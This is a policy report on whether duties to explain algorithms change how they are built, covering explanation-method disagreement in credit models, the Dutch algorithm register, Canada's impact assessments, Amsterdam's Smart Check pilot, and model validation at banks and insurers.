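A lender that finds an inaccurate reason in a notice can change the model, the explainer, the way it groups inputs or the wording. Changing the wording often takes the least work. Suppose a notice says "credit usage too high" to a customer whose score fell because she hardly used her cards. The lender could add a monotonic constraint to the model so that lower usage never reduces a score, but it could also just delete "too high". A duty to give accurate reasons is therefore more likely to lead lenders to change the model when notices must be more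 specific.

### When accepted methods disagree

Two accepted methods for explaining a model can give different reasons for the same decision, which researchers call the disagreement problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier test of six methods on four benchmarks, which found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. A rank correlation is 1 when two methods put the inputs in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. If one method ranks four inputs A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, C, A, D, the correlation is 0.4.

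Explanation methods can even give conflicting answers about whether an input raised or lowered a prediction. *XALIGN* (2026) compared LIME with two ways of estimating Shapley values, in case studies that included German credit data, and the results sometimes differed on the direction or size of an input's effect. *XALIGN* treats such conflicts as a reason for an analyst to look more closely before acting on a prediction, because the model may be unstable for that kind of case or have been trained on few similar ones.

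In the FinRegLab and Stanford study, each Shapley tool listed four inputs, and any two lists shared an average of 2.4 for the logistic regression but only 1.3 for complex models. Lists from tools limited to harmful inputs shared 1.8 for complex models. Most of the disagreement among the best tools disappeared when Blattner and colleagues grouped related inputs, since one tool might list 30-day mortgage delinquencies and another 60-day ones. A notice citing "mortgage delinquency" would be right in either case but would give the applicant less information.

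Explanation methods disagree partly because they measure different things. To measure what an input contributes, a method has to withhold it from the model and put something in its place. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to the choice of replacement and to how methods treat interactions between inputs. It shows that related inputs can cause disagreement even when no inputs interact.

Suppose a model scores people only on their card balances, and people with high balances usually have high utilisation too. One method of explaining a score replaces the person's balance with balances from random applicants. It attributes none of the score to utilisation, because the model never uses it. Another method estimates the balance from the person's utilisation, so it attributes some of the score to utilisation. The second method may be useful for studying borrowers, but US lenders must report the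 factors they actually considered, which seems to favour the first.

When two methods give conflicting explanations, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking that both explain the same output, start from the same baseline and hide inputs in the same way. An analyst should also check that neither result is a rough estimate. The conflict suggests a real problem only if both methods pass. Regulators could require lenders to run these checks, but a lender that may choose any defensible method has little reason to look for a second one that contradicts the first.

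The same explanation method can also give different reasons for the same prediction when the model changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared explanations for pairs of models that made the same prediction, with 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5. Explanations were mostly similar for models of the same type, but often differed between tree-based and linear models. In one illustration, two models rate a defendant as high-risk, but the explanation for XGBoost is mainly prior convictions and the explanation for logistic regression is mainly age.

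Linear models cannot represent interactions, which helps explain the gap. In a linear model, an input's Shapley value is

w × (x − average x)

where w is the input's weight and x is the person's value. Nothing else about the person affects it. In a tree-based model, a missed payment can count for more if the person also has high balances.

These conflicts do not show that either explanation is wrong, because models that gave the same yes-or-no answer could have reached it through different scores. If the models had given the same score for every possible person, their Shapley values would have matched. A lender's adverse-action notice has to give the reasons its own model refused the applicant, so two lenders' notices may properly differ.

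But the result gives lenders a questionable way to respond to a duty to explain. A lender with two equally accurate models could choose the one whose reasons look better in a notice. The duty would then have changed which design the lender launched, but applicants might gain nothing from the change.

### Whether clearer rules produce better explanations

Regulators could try to prevent poor explanations by writing more precise rules. Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues tested this on a small scale in *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (FAccT conference, 2024). During a ten-week summer programme, a sociology undergraduate wrote a new draft policy each week for seven weeks, and a computer science undergraduate tried to comply with each draft. A professor and a doctoral student advised each of them.

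The computer scientist wrote explanations for models that predicted outcomes such as heart disease, sepsis and loan default. She also looked for loopholes by writing bad explanations that met the rules. In one case, she deliberately trained a sepsis model on unbalanced data and explained that the model gave heavy weight to age only in people over 50. The policy side noticed that something was wrong and asked questions that exposed the bias, even though the team had not yet agreed on what a good explanation was.

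Early drafts of the disclosure requirements were vague. Developers had to disclose a tool's "general functional nature" in plain language, and a computer scientist did not know what to write beyond naming the model. The requirement to state the tool's "confidence" was also confusing, because it could have meant the model's certainty, its overall accuracy or the reliability of the explanation.

More precise requirements sometimes made the explanations worse. One draft limited explanations to three lines of 12-point type, which left too little room for useful information and ruled out charts. After the team dropped the limit, explanations became longer but easier to understand. By the seventh week, the draft specified an audience and purpose, and required an eighth-grade reading level, an example of misuse and an explanation of each result. Nahar and colleagues judged the later drafts and explanations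 better.

That is weak evidence that clearer rules work. The team graded its own results, had no comparison group and gained seven weeks of practice during the study. The last draft also didn't require developers to show that anyone understood the explanations, although the team had concluded that showing this would often take studies with real users. Some of the same researchers later ran larger experiments with graduate students, and the policy's length and stated purpose made almost no difference.

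The 2024 experiment also shows how easily a team can favour a helpful explanation over an accurate one. An early explanation of the heart-disease model listed age and sex as key factors. The policy side preferred a later version that also showed cholesterol, because patients could do something about it. That makes the explanation more useful, but it isn't evidence that the model relied on cholesterol as much as the chart suggested.

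The team mostly used complex models such as random forests, XGBoost and neural networks, and the experiment was about how to explain them. It therefore offers no evidence that clearer rules lead developers to build simpler models.

### The argument that accurate, simple explanations are impossible

Rao (2025) argues in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that some explanation rules require something mathematically impossible. He treats an explanation as a simpler model that imitates the original, much like a lender's proxy. He measures the complexity of each model by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its outputs (its Kolmogorov complexity).

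His central result, which follows almost directly from that definition, is that an explanation g that is less complex than the model f it explains must disagree with f on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, any program for g would also be a program for f, so f would be no more complex than g. A rule that demands a simpler imitation with no errors is therefore impossible to meet.

Rao then argues that regulators cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, understandable explanations and negligible error all at once. His proof assumes that the error grows with the gap in complexity, but his earlier result shows only that the largest error is at least the smallest possible difference between two outputs. If a model scores people in whole points, that minimum is one point, however complex the model is.

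A very complex model can have a simple and nearly perfect explanation. A lender could take a ten-line scorecard and use an enormous table of random numbers to adjust each possible applicant's score by up to a hundredth of a point. The shortest program that reproduced this model exactly would be huge, but the scorecard alone would predict every score to within a hundredth of a point.

Another of Rao's theorems is too strong as stated. He claims that, for functions whose yes-or-no answers are set at random, almost any explanation shorter than the full table of answers must be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. But a program could store the right answers for 60% of the inputs and say "no" to the rest. It would be wrong on only about 20% of inputs and much shorter than the full table. Rao's calculation does support the claim for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. So some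 models have no short, accurate imitation, and no rule can guarantee one for every model a firm might build.

This doesn't rule out most of the explanations that the law now requires. An adverse-action notice, for example, is not meant to reproduce the model's scores. Even an explanation that does imitate the model may only have to do so for people similar to the applicant. Rao shows that such an explanation need never have a larger error than an equally complex imitation of the whole model. A firm can also avoid the problem by building a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation.

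Program length is also a poor measure of what people can understand. A few lines of code can generate numbers that nobody could predict by eye, while a long price list is easy to read.

Rao suggests that the EU's AI Act and the 2011 US guidance on model risk may contain contradictory requirements. But neither sets a maximum complexity or a maximum error, so his theorem cannot show that they are impossible to meet. Without such limits, a poor explanation could pass. Rao recommends that rules state what kind of explanation is acceptable and how much error it may contain. A firm whose model could not meet such a limit would have to simplify the model, find a better explanation or not use the model.

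## Public registers and impact assessments for government algorithms

A public body that describes its algorithms in a public register may not know whether anyone will read the entry, whereas a lender sends its reasons to the person it refused, and an insurer files its model with an official whose job is to question it. An impact assessment, in which officials answer set questions about a planned system's risks, has a similar weakness if nobody checks the answers. Either duty could still change what gets built if officials reconsider a system while writing about it, or expect critics to find what they wrote.

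### What a register entry contains

The Netherlands opened its national register in December 2022, after a scandal in which officials used an algorithm to look for childcare-benefit fraud and wrongly accused thousands of parents. An entry lists administrative facts, such as a contact and the algorithm's status (in development, in use or out of use). It also covers the algorithm's purpose, the considerations for and against it, its data and technical design, what staff do with its output, and how the agency manages the risks. A separate field lists any impact assessments.

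Agencies write their own register entries. *AI Registers for Public Organizations* (Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, 2023) describes how six Dutch public organisations did this. Staff listed their algorithms, classified them by risk and gathered documentation in an internal register. They then reviewed the entries, rewrote them for outsiders and published them, and had to keep them up to date until the algorithm went out of use. Some organisations saw the register as an endpoint, while others used it to govern their algorithms.

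An agency can publish an entry while it is still developing an algorithm, but no law requires it to publish one, before launch or after. According to the Algorithm Register's website, a legal obligation is coming, but in September 2025 the junior interior minister told parliament that the time was not right for one (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). He preferred to turn the government's Algorithm Framework, a guide to the rules on algorithms, into a standard that auditors could check compliance with.

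A missing register entry doesn't stop an agency from using an algorithm, and residents can't ask an administrative court to review the agency's choice to use it. Under Dutch law that choice is not a "decision", so a challenge to the algorithm itself has to go to the civil courts (Verboeket and Van den Brink, *Netherlands*, 2026).

In October 2024 the national audit office found that only 5% of the central government's AI systems were in the register (DutchNews.nl, 2024). The register grew from 675 entries at the start of 2025 to 1,000 by that September. By April 2026 more than 500 organisations had published over 1,300 entries, and the interior ministry was aiming for 1,600 by the end of the year (Digital Government, *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success*, 2026).

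Three other registers differ from this one mainly in their legal force:

| Register | Legal status | Due before launch? | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch national register | Voluntary in law, though ministries have made commitments to parliament | No | Over 1,300 (April 2026) |
| Amsterdam's city register | City policy; merged into the national register on 1 January 2025 | No | None of its own now |
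| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Mandatory for central departments as government policy, not by statute | No | A few dozen in early 2025 |
| EU AI Act database | Legal duty for most high-risk AI systems | Yes | Too early to judge |

The UK standard is a template with a short summary for the public and a longer technical part. Only the EU database makes registration a condition of launch. Companies will have to register high-risk systems before selling them, and public bodies before using them, although entries on policing and migration will go into a non-public part. It is too early to tell from the database how agencies respond, because the main duties for high-risk systems have not started. One of these duties, a test that some organisations must carry out before using such a system, applies from December 2027 (Monterie, 2026, *AP waarschuwt*).

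### What officials meant by a disciplining effect

To find out what the Dutch registers had achieved, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people and analysed 33 policy documents for *Algorithm Registers*. The interviewees worked either for the public organisations that create registers or for the oversight authorities and non-governmental watchdogs meant to use them.

She found that public organisations disclosed information selectively, and that neither the authorities nor the watchdogs found the registers useful. But she also found signs that registers could lead to more responsible use of algorithms, partly through a "potential disciplining effect" on the organisations that fill them in. She concluded that registers were not yet a meaningful tool for transparency but were "a meaningful box-ticking exercise".

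Her 2023 presentation with van Vliet, which drew on 20 interviews, helps explain why registers disappointed their users. One interviewee mainly wanted to know whether an agency was using algorithms at all, to track risks. Another wanted to know how a system was built and maintained, what checks it contained and how much energy it used. Writing one entry that suits both is difficult. A third recalled that the register was originally meant to let citizens verify that algorithms did not unlawfully discriminate. The goal had since become more transparency in general, which made it hard to say what an entry needed to include.

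The same presentation lists greater awareness, better decisions, identifying risks, compliance and the disciplining effect, which is the idea that people behave better when others can see them. One interviewee said that openness lets people see that civil servants are doing their job properly, and thought the same effect "would also apply to algorithms". Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet illustrated the effect with the panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates never know whether a guard is watching them.

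The interviewee was predicting an effect rather than describing an actual change to an algorithm. Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*, a summary of the doctoral thesis that Nieuwenhuizen defended in September 2025, states more confidently that public organisations often improve their "algorithmic processes" when they have to give insight into their algorithms. But an agency could improve its process by adding a review meeting and still launch the same model.

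Her finding that watchdogs got little use from the registers also casts some doubt on the prediction, since officials who learn that nobody is watching have little reason to behave as if someone is. But occasional checks may be enough to influence officials. In *AVG Onderzoek* (Bagchi, 2025), the digital rights group Bits of Freedom used the national register and other public documents to check how the ten largest Dutch municipalities complied with data-protection law. An official who has seen their city in such a report may write the next register entry more carefully.

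To confirm that these duties affect design, researchers would need dated records from inside an agency. Convincing evidence might include a draft entry that lists postcode as an input, an email from a colleague asking how the agency would defend that in public, and a later version of the model without postcode. Interviews can suggest where to look, but employees have reasons to describe their employer's transparency favourably.

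### Canada's impact assessment, step by step

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the final results before they put an automated decision system into production. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, which are decisions that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

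The department starts by answering a questionnaire about the people it serves, its business process, its data and the design of the system. The government recommends that a team with expertise in all of these areas answer it. The answers produce a percentage score, which places the project in one of four impact levels.

Departments score their own projects, and an older page on the tool, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, told them to choose the lowest-scoring option if they did not know an answer. A department that knew less about its system could therefore score lower and might need fewer safeguards. Suppose a project would score 30% if officials knew everything about it, which is above the 25% cutoff for level 2. If they bought the model from a vendor and can't answer questions worth 7 percentage points, the project scores 23% and falls into level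 1.

The level then determines what the department owes. The directive's original 2019 text set these requirements:

| Level | Likely effect of the decisions | Explanation to the people affected | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none, and brief | A general explanation of common results, for example on a website | None |
| 2 | Moderate and probably short-term | On request, after a refusal | At least one expert |
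| 3 | High and hard to reverse | With every refusal | At least one expert |
| 4 | Very high and irreversible | With every refusal | At least two experts |

At levels 3 and 4, the 2019 text also required a person to make the final decision. This requirement could change how a system operates more than any explanation would, because a department that had planned to automate refusals would have to keep staff to make those decisions.

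Peer review still begins at level 2, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. At first, a department could launch a system before the peer review was finished. During the directive's third review, officials proposed requiring departments to complete the peer review before production and publish it in full or in summary, according to Government of Canada consultation slides. The government later adopted the change. Reviewers are now more likely to influence the design, because they can ask for a different model before launch without asking the department to replace a working system.

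A department can't lower a project's impact level just by putting the required safeguards in place. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, those measures may reduce the risks, but the level changes only if the department completes a new assessment with updated information about the project. If a project scores 52% and level 3 starts just above 50%, the team could avoid the level 3 requirements by changing the design, either by dropping a sensitive source of data or by narrowing what the system decides. The team could also answer a borderline question more favorably, which could lower the score without changing the system.

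*AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) names the employment and transport agencies, the veterans' department and the national police among the departments that have used the tool to assess their systems. This shows some compliance, but not what share of systems departments assess. The published results also can't show whether an assessment changed a system, because departments publish only the final version. If a first draft scored 52% and the team then removed a data source, the public would see only the lower score. US lenders leave a similar gap when they don't document the variables they considered and dropped.

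The Canadian government's own *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* discusses explanation, peer review and the timing of publication under the heading of challenges and risks. Researchers could learn more by asking departments for their earlier drafts, the peer reviewers' comments and the dates when the model changed.

### Smart Check: built carefully, then dropped

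Amsterdam kept better records of Smart Check, a project it abandoned. The city began designing the model in 2019 to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. An investigation can delay payments and may involve a request for bank records or an unannounced home visit, and investigators found nothing wrong in more than half of cases. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

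The team chose an interpretable model called an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The team trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

Several reviewers approved the project, including the city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte. The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed it. The council's feedback led the team to use fewer variables and exclude age. In March 2022 the council still called on the city to stop the project, arguing that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

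The city continued with the model and tested it for bias that May. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city's caseworkers had the opposite bias, against Dutch nationals and women.

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias remained. It retrained the model, giving less weight to past cases in which non-Western applicants had made meaningful errors and more weight to similar cases involving Western applicants. The retrained model was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved a closer look.

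Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal rates for two large groups could hide unequal rates within them. If the model wrongly flags 10% of both Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the non-Dutch group has as many women as men, it could still be wrongly flagging 16% of the non-Dutch women and 4% of the non-Dutch men.

In spring 2023 the city submitted Smart Check to the Algorithm Register and began a pilot on real applications. A caseworker also reviewed each application for comparison. Over nearly 1,600 applications, the model flagged more people than the caseworkers' process had, and it was no better at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny. The model was also biased again, this time against Dutch nationals and women. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project that November. It had cost roughly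 €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Which part of the process stopped it

The register entry is an unlikely cause, because the city wrote it before it had any pilot results and went ahead with the pilot anyway. The city last changed the entry, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, in September 2025. It marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists more equal treatment, better selection and fewer unnecessary investigations as advantages of the model. It doesn't include the pilot results, which undercut all three.

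An interpretable model did not prevent the failure either. Anyone with access to Smart Check could see how each input affected a score, but not whether the scores would be fair and accurate for new applicants. The city learned that only by running the model on new applications and comparing its performance with that of caseworkers. It would probably have reached the same result without the register entry, but might well have put a biased model into regular use if it had skipped the pilot.

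Despite these results, Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, and others on the team wanted more time, perhaps 12 months, to refine the model. Groot Wassink later said that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The prospect of explaining the results in public therefore also seems to have mattered. But he would have had to answer to an elected city council even without a register.

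Smart Check changed at least twice before the final decision. Objections from the Participation Council led the team to remove inputs, and the bias test led it to retrain the model. Before each change, the city had either shown its plans or results to people who could object or set a test that the project could fail. The value the city placed on explanations may also have led the team to choose an interpretable model, but Pulitzer Center does not report what the team would have built otherwise.

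The journalists needed much more than the register entry to test the model. They obtained several versions of it and data on real applicants through a public records request. They confirmed the city's findings on bias and found that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city had not checked.

Dropping the model did not make the process fair, because the city went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that many of the objections to the model applied to the caseworkers too. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

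### Box-ticking or second thoughts

Two government audits published in October 2026 support critics who call registers a box-ticking exercise. According to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), the central government's audit service checked 37 entries from ten organisations. Agencies almost always filled in the administrative fields properly, but most of the substantive fields departed from the publication standard. The considerations field listed almost only advantages, as in Smart Check's entry. The impact assessment field was empty in two-thirds of the entries, and outsiders could not follow a third of all entries.

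An agency can publish an entry without weighing the case against its algorithm. Nobody rejects entries that lack an understandable explanation, although according to the Algorithm Register's website, filling in the register "forces" the government to explain itself in an understandable way. Even when an agency has carried out an assessment, it may be superficial. An evaluation of the Dutch human rights assessment for algorithms found that its depth varied greatly in practice, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026).

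The second audit looked at the Algorithm Framework, which the junior minister had relied on when he decided against a legal duty. Six of the eight organisations in the audit had been largely unaware of the framework. Only three could largely show that their algorithm complied with data-protection law, and only two algorithms had measurable indicators tied to their purpose. Without such indicators, an agency can't tell whether its algorithm works, even if its register entry is well written.

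Agencies also have legitimate reasons to leave information out of the register. For example, a fraudster who knows which facts raise a risk score can try to avoid them. Under a late-2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, agencies may omit such details or an entire algorithm if they can justify it. This weakens the register most for algorithms that select people for investigation, the kind that caused the childcare scandal.

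The main argument for registers is that they get agencies to list their algorithms, and an agency can't reconsider an algorithm it doesn't know it has. The Dutch competition authority, the ACM, has published 15 entries. In Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026), Kari Spijker, who works on algorithm governance at the ACM, says that registration made staff ask what counted as an algorithm and led them to update and expand their internal list. The government website that published her account promotes the register, but her claim is modest and plausible.

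Inventories still have large gaps. Five of the ten organisations in the audit of entries had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and two called this a blind spot. It was sometimes unclear whether the developer or the user should register an algorithm. Agencies are least likely to understand the algorithms they buy, so having to write entries for those might prompt the most questions.

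There is much less evidence that having to publish an algorithm makes officials reconsider it. Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's digital rights team, told Digital Government that being open about an algorithm pushes an organisation to stay critical, but she did not give an example of a changed model. In 2025 the tax authority had counted 84 algorithms in the main category for publication and published 35 entries, according to the Ministerie van Financiën. The authority expected the final number to change, partly because some of the algorithms would never go into operation. The ministry gave no reasons for dropping them. Officials may have dropped some because they did not want to defend them in public, which would be an effect on design, but they could equally have run out of money or found that the algorithms didn't work.

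Central government bodies have agreed to register their risk-selection algorithms by the end of 2026. Municipalities use similar tools but are registering them without that deadline, so researchers could compare the two groups to see whether registration makes agencies reconsider their algorithms. If it does, central bodies should drop or alter more of them than municipalities do in the months before the deadline. However, central bodies must also mention automated risk selection in their privacy statements by 31 December, which could also cause such changes. Researchers would also need the agencies' internal lists, because an algorithm dropped before the deadline may never appear in the register.

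## Review inside banks and insurers before a model goes live

At a large US bank, staff who did not build a model review it and can stop their colleagues from using it. This review, called model validation, happens mostly before launch, when developers can still change the model. By contrast, nobody has the job of rejecting a Dutch agency's register entry, so an agency can publish one that explains almost nothing. Outsiders seldom see the results of validation, so the evidence comes mainly from regulators' guidance and banks' own accounts.

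### From proposal to launch at a large bank

Suppose a bank wants to replace the logistic regression it uses for credit-card approvals with gradient-boosted trees. FinRegLab describes the steps large banks follow when they build such a model in-house.

The developers first check that the data includes enough defaults among each kind of customer, and they set aside some later loans that they will not use in training. As they work, they write down their choices of data, inputs and settings, such as the number and depth of the trees. They then pick a "champion", the version they want to launch.

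Formal validation begins when the chosen model is finished or nearly so. If the validators then object to the training data, the developers have to redo much of their work and the launch is delayed. Many banks therefore let validators comment on the main design choices during development. Validators probably have the most influence at this stage, but one who accepted the data early may find it awkward to object to it during the formal review. FinRegLab stresses that this review has to stay independent.

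The validators first try to rebuild the model from the data. This can be hard with machine learning, because training involves randomness and depends on open-source software that is often updated. Next they ask whether the design makes sense. Many use Shapley values, or plots of how the predicted risk changes with one input, to look for relationships they can't justify, such as predicted risk falling as missed payments rise.

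Reviewers also ask whether the bank needs such a complex model. Some banks make developers build a traditional model as a benchmark. Developers generally propose the more complex model only if it predicts better, but banks disagree about how much better it has to be. Suppose the complex model would save $3 million a year in losses and cost $1 million more to run. One bank might approve it, while another might want a larger saving before accepting a model that its staff find harder to follow.

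The validators also test for ways the model could fail after launch. They run it on the later loans to see whether it has overfitted, and change its inputs slightly to see whether the scores change a lot. Some banks also compare which applicants the old and new models would approve. If each model approves 6,000 of 10,000 applicants but only 5,500 are approved by both, 500 people would gain approval under the new model and 500 would lose it. The validators can then examine those two groups.

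FinRegLab says it is generally more efficient to build the process for adverse-action notices after the bank has approved its chosen model. Sometimes that work leads developers to change the model, which then needs another review. This order makes it harder to change a model to improve its explanations. If one input produces a confusing reason, a developer can reword the reason in an afternoon, but removing the input means the model must be validated again.

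A model can also pass with conditions. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) advised banks to prohibit or very tightly restrict the use of a model with significant deficiencies until those deficiencies were fixed. A bank might limit a new model to small credit lines, for instance. If the deficiencies were too severe to fix, the bank was supposed to reject the model.

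Before launch, reviewers also check the plan for monitoring the model, including what staff will do if its performance or the pattern of scores changes substantially. Under the 2011 guidance, a model probably needs revision if employees often overrule it or if their overrides consistently improve the results.

The guidance also explained why a bank shouldn't leave criticism of a model to the managers who use it. They are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and they tend to focus on whatever affects their performance or pay. A sales manager may complain about a model that rejects too many customers, but she has little reason to object to one that approves too many.

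### The guidance that replaced the 2011 text

On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the regulators also rescinded 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. FinRegLab published its framework the same month, but the practices it describes developed under the 2011 guidance.

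| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | All banks, with less expected of those that use few models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Status | Supervisory expectations | Departing from it brings no supervisory criticism by itself |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Validators | Generally people with no part in building or using the model and no stake in the result | The rigour of the review matters more than the bank's organisational structure |
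| Validation before first use | Expected, with safeguards if a lack of data makes it unfeasible | Usual, but an urgent business need may justify using the model first |
| Later reviews | At least once a year | As often as suits the model |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand it | "Adequate" |

The new text keeps the idea of effective challenge, but a developer who wants to launch quickly can now argue more easily that a review can wait.

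Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe banking. Annual reviews are only advised, but a statute requires accurate notices, so the duty to send them now matters more by comparison. A bank that can't say why its model refused someone may be breaking the law.

The 2026 guidance also weakens the link between validation and explanation. It advises validators to assess a model's conceptual soundness, but says that for some models, examining the underlying theory may be less practical than measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others. A validator could therefore accept a model because its predictions compare well with those of a benchmark, even if nobody can readily explain the model.

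The guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with some independence. The regulators called them "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to choose suitable controls. According to the accounting firm KPMG (2026), the regulators plan to ask for public input on such models.

### What the files leave out

The old guidance called for documented evidence behind "all model choices" and described comparison with alternative approaches as a fundamental part of sound modelling. Banks seem to have followed only part of this. FinRegLab reports that they generally don't document what they left out of a traditional model and seldom evaluate many alternatives.

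FinRegLab illustrates the problem with four similar measures of a borrower's credit: her highest limit on a bank card, including cards on which she is only an authorised user; the same limit without those cards; her highest limit on a store card; and her highest limit on any revolving credit except home-equity lines. A developer might put two of these into a logistic regression without knowing what separate risk each one captures, or when one of the two left out would have predicted better.

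Nobody could test every alternative. Four possible inputs can form 15 different models, and 20 can form more than a million, even before anyone changes the type of model. But a bank could give its validator a short list of serious alternatives, with the reason it rejected each. The validator could then ask whether the bank passed over a model that was nearly as accurate and easier to explain, rather than examining only the chosen model.

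Machine learning may leave a better record of the work done after developers have settled on a model's inputs. According to FinRegLab, they make fewer decisions by hand at that stage, and those decisions are easier to document. A computer can try hundreds of combinations of settings and log the result of each, while a developer who adjusts a regression by judgement may record only the final version. A bank could therefore have a thinner record of how it built its simple model than of how it built its complex one.

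### How often review stops or changes a model

Banks generally keep validation reports private, so outsiders can't calculate how often validators delay, alter or reject models. The 2011 guidance suggested that a bank could show its validators had influence by pointing to "a pattern of actual instances" in which validation had led to appropriate changes in models or in how staff used them. A regulator with access to the files of several banks could count these instances and publish the totals without naming anyone.

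Drawing on testimony, FinRegLab reports that validation has prompted lenders to change how they handled particular variables, such as one whose performance was unstable. In these cases review affected design, though FinRegLab doesn't say how common they are.

Even a published rejection rate would be hard to interpret. Suppose two banks each propose a hundred models, and ten at each bank have a serious flaw. One bank finds the flaws in formal validation and rejects the ten models. The other finds the flaws in early meetings, corrects them and rejects no models. Judged by its rejection rate, the second bank's review would look useless, although it affected as many models at less cost.

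Surveys suggest that firms often launch AI before they fully understand it. In the 2024 survey by British regulators, only 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used. Firms rated themselves, and a bank can test a purchased model thoroughly without knowing how it works internally. But firms that reported a partial understanding were already using AI, so their internal reviews can't have required full understanding before launch.

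### What insurers have to show about their controls

Insurance regulators have begun asking how insurers manage their models, as well as asking about the models used in rate filings. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin, a text that each state can issue to the insurers it regulates. It tells insurers to have a written programme for the responsible use of AI in decisions that insurance law covers. Senior managers run the programme and answer to the board. The programme has to cover testing, internal controls and systems bought from vendors.

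The bulletin reminds insurers that existing law applies to decisions made with AI, and that regulators may ask for their documentation. It lets them adjust their controls to the risk, and they should consider, among other factors, how easily they can explain the outcome to the customer. If a model is hard to explain, the bulletin allows an insurer to add tests or human review, or to choose another model.

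Colorado made similar duties binding. Its regulation first applied to life insurers in November 2023, and the state extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025. The regulation covers algorithms and predictive models that use external data about consumers, such as credit information. Insurers must keep an up-to-date inventory of these models, explain any material changes to that inventory, test for unfair discrimination and monitor how the models perform. They report to the state on their compliance, and any that can't attest to it must submit a plan to correct the problem.

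The requirement to give reasons for changes could help researchers more than most registers do, because an insurer's inventory should show when and why it replaced a model. A record that the insurer withdrew a model after a test for discrimination would be good evidence that testing changed what it used, and a record that it withdrew one because nobody could explain it would be even better evidence that a duty to explain had that effect. But these records go to the insurance department, so the public may never see them.

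In the NAIC's 2025 survey of 93 health insurers in 16 states, 84% said they used AI or machine learning, and 92% said they had governance principles modelled on the NAIC's own. But an insurer can adopt principles without changing any model, and the companies knew regulators would read their answers.

### The pilot in twelve states

The NAIC wrote a questionnaire, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, to check whether such principles have any effect. Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began piloting it in March 2026. According to NAIC (2026), some states used it during examinations they had already planned, while others sent it separately. Their regulators met nearly every week to compare experiences.

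The draft has four parts:

- **Exhibit A** counts the insurer's AI systems in each area, such as claims or pricing, and the models that directly affect consumers or have a material financial impact.
- **Exhibit B** asks how the insurer governs them. Questions include whether the people who test a model are independent of those who developed it, and how the company ensures that its models are explainable.
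- **Exhibit C** covers high-risk models.
- **Exhibit D** covers the data they use.

A regulator can stop after Exhibit A if the insurer uses little AI or uses it only where the risk is low. The supplement doesn't require insurers to get approval before launching a model, and its governance questions, according to the draft, create no new requirements. An insurer that can't explain a model could say so on the form without violating the supplement, though the answer might lead an examiner to look for violations of other laws.

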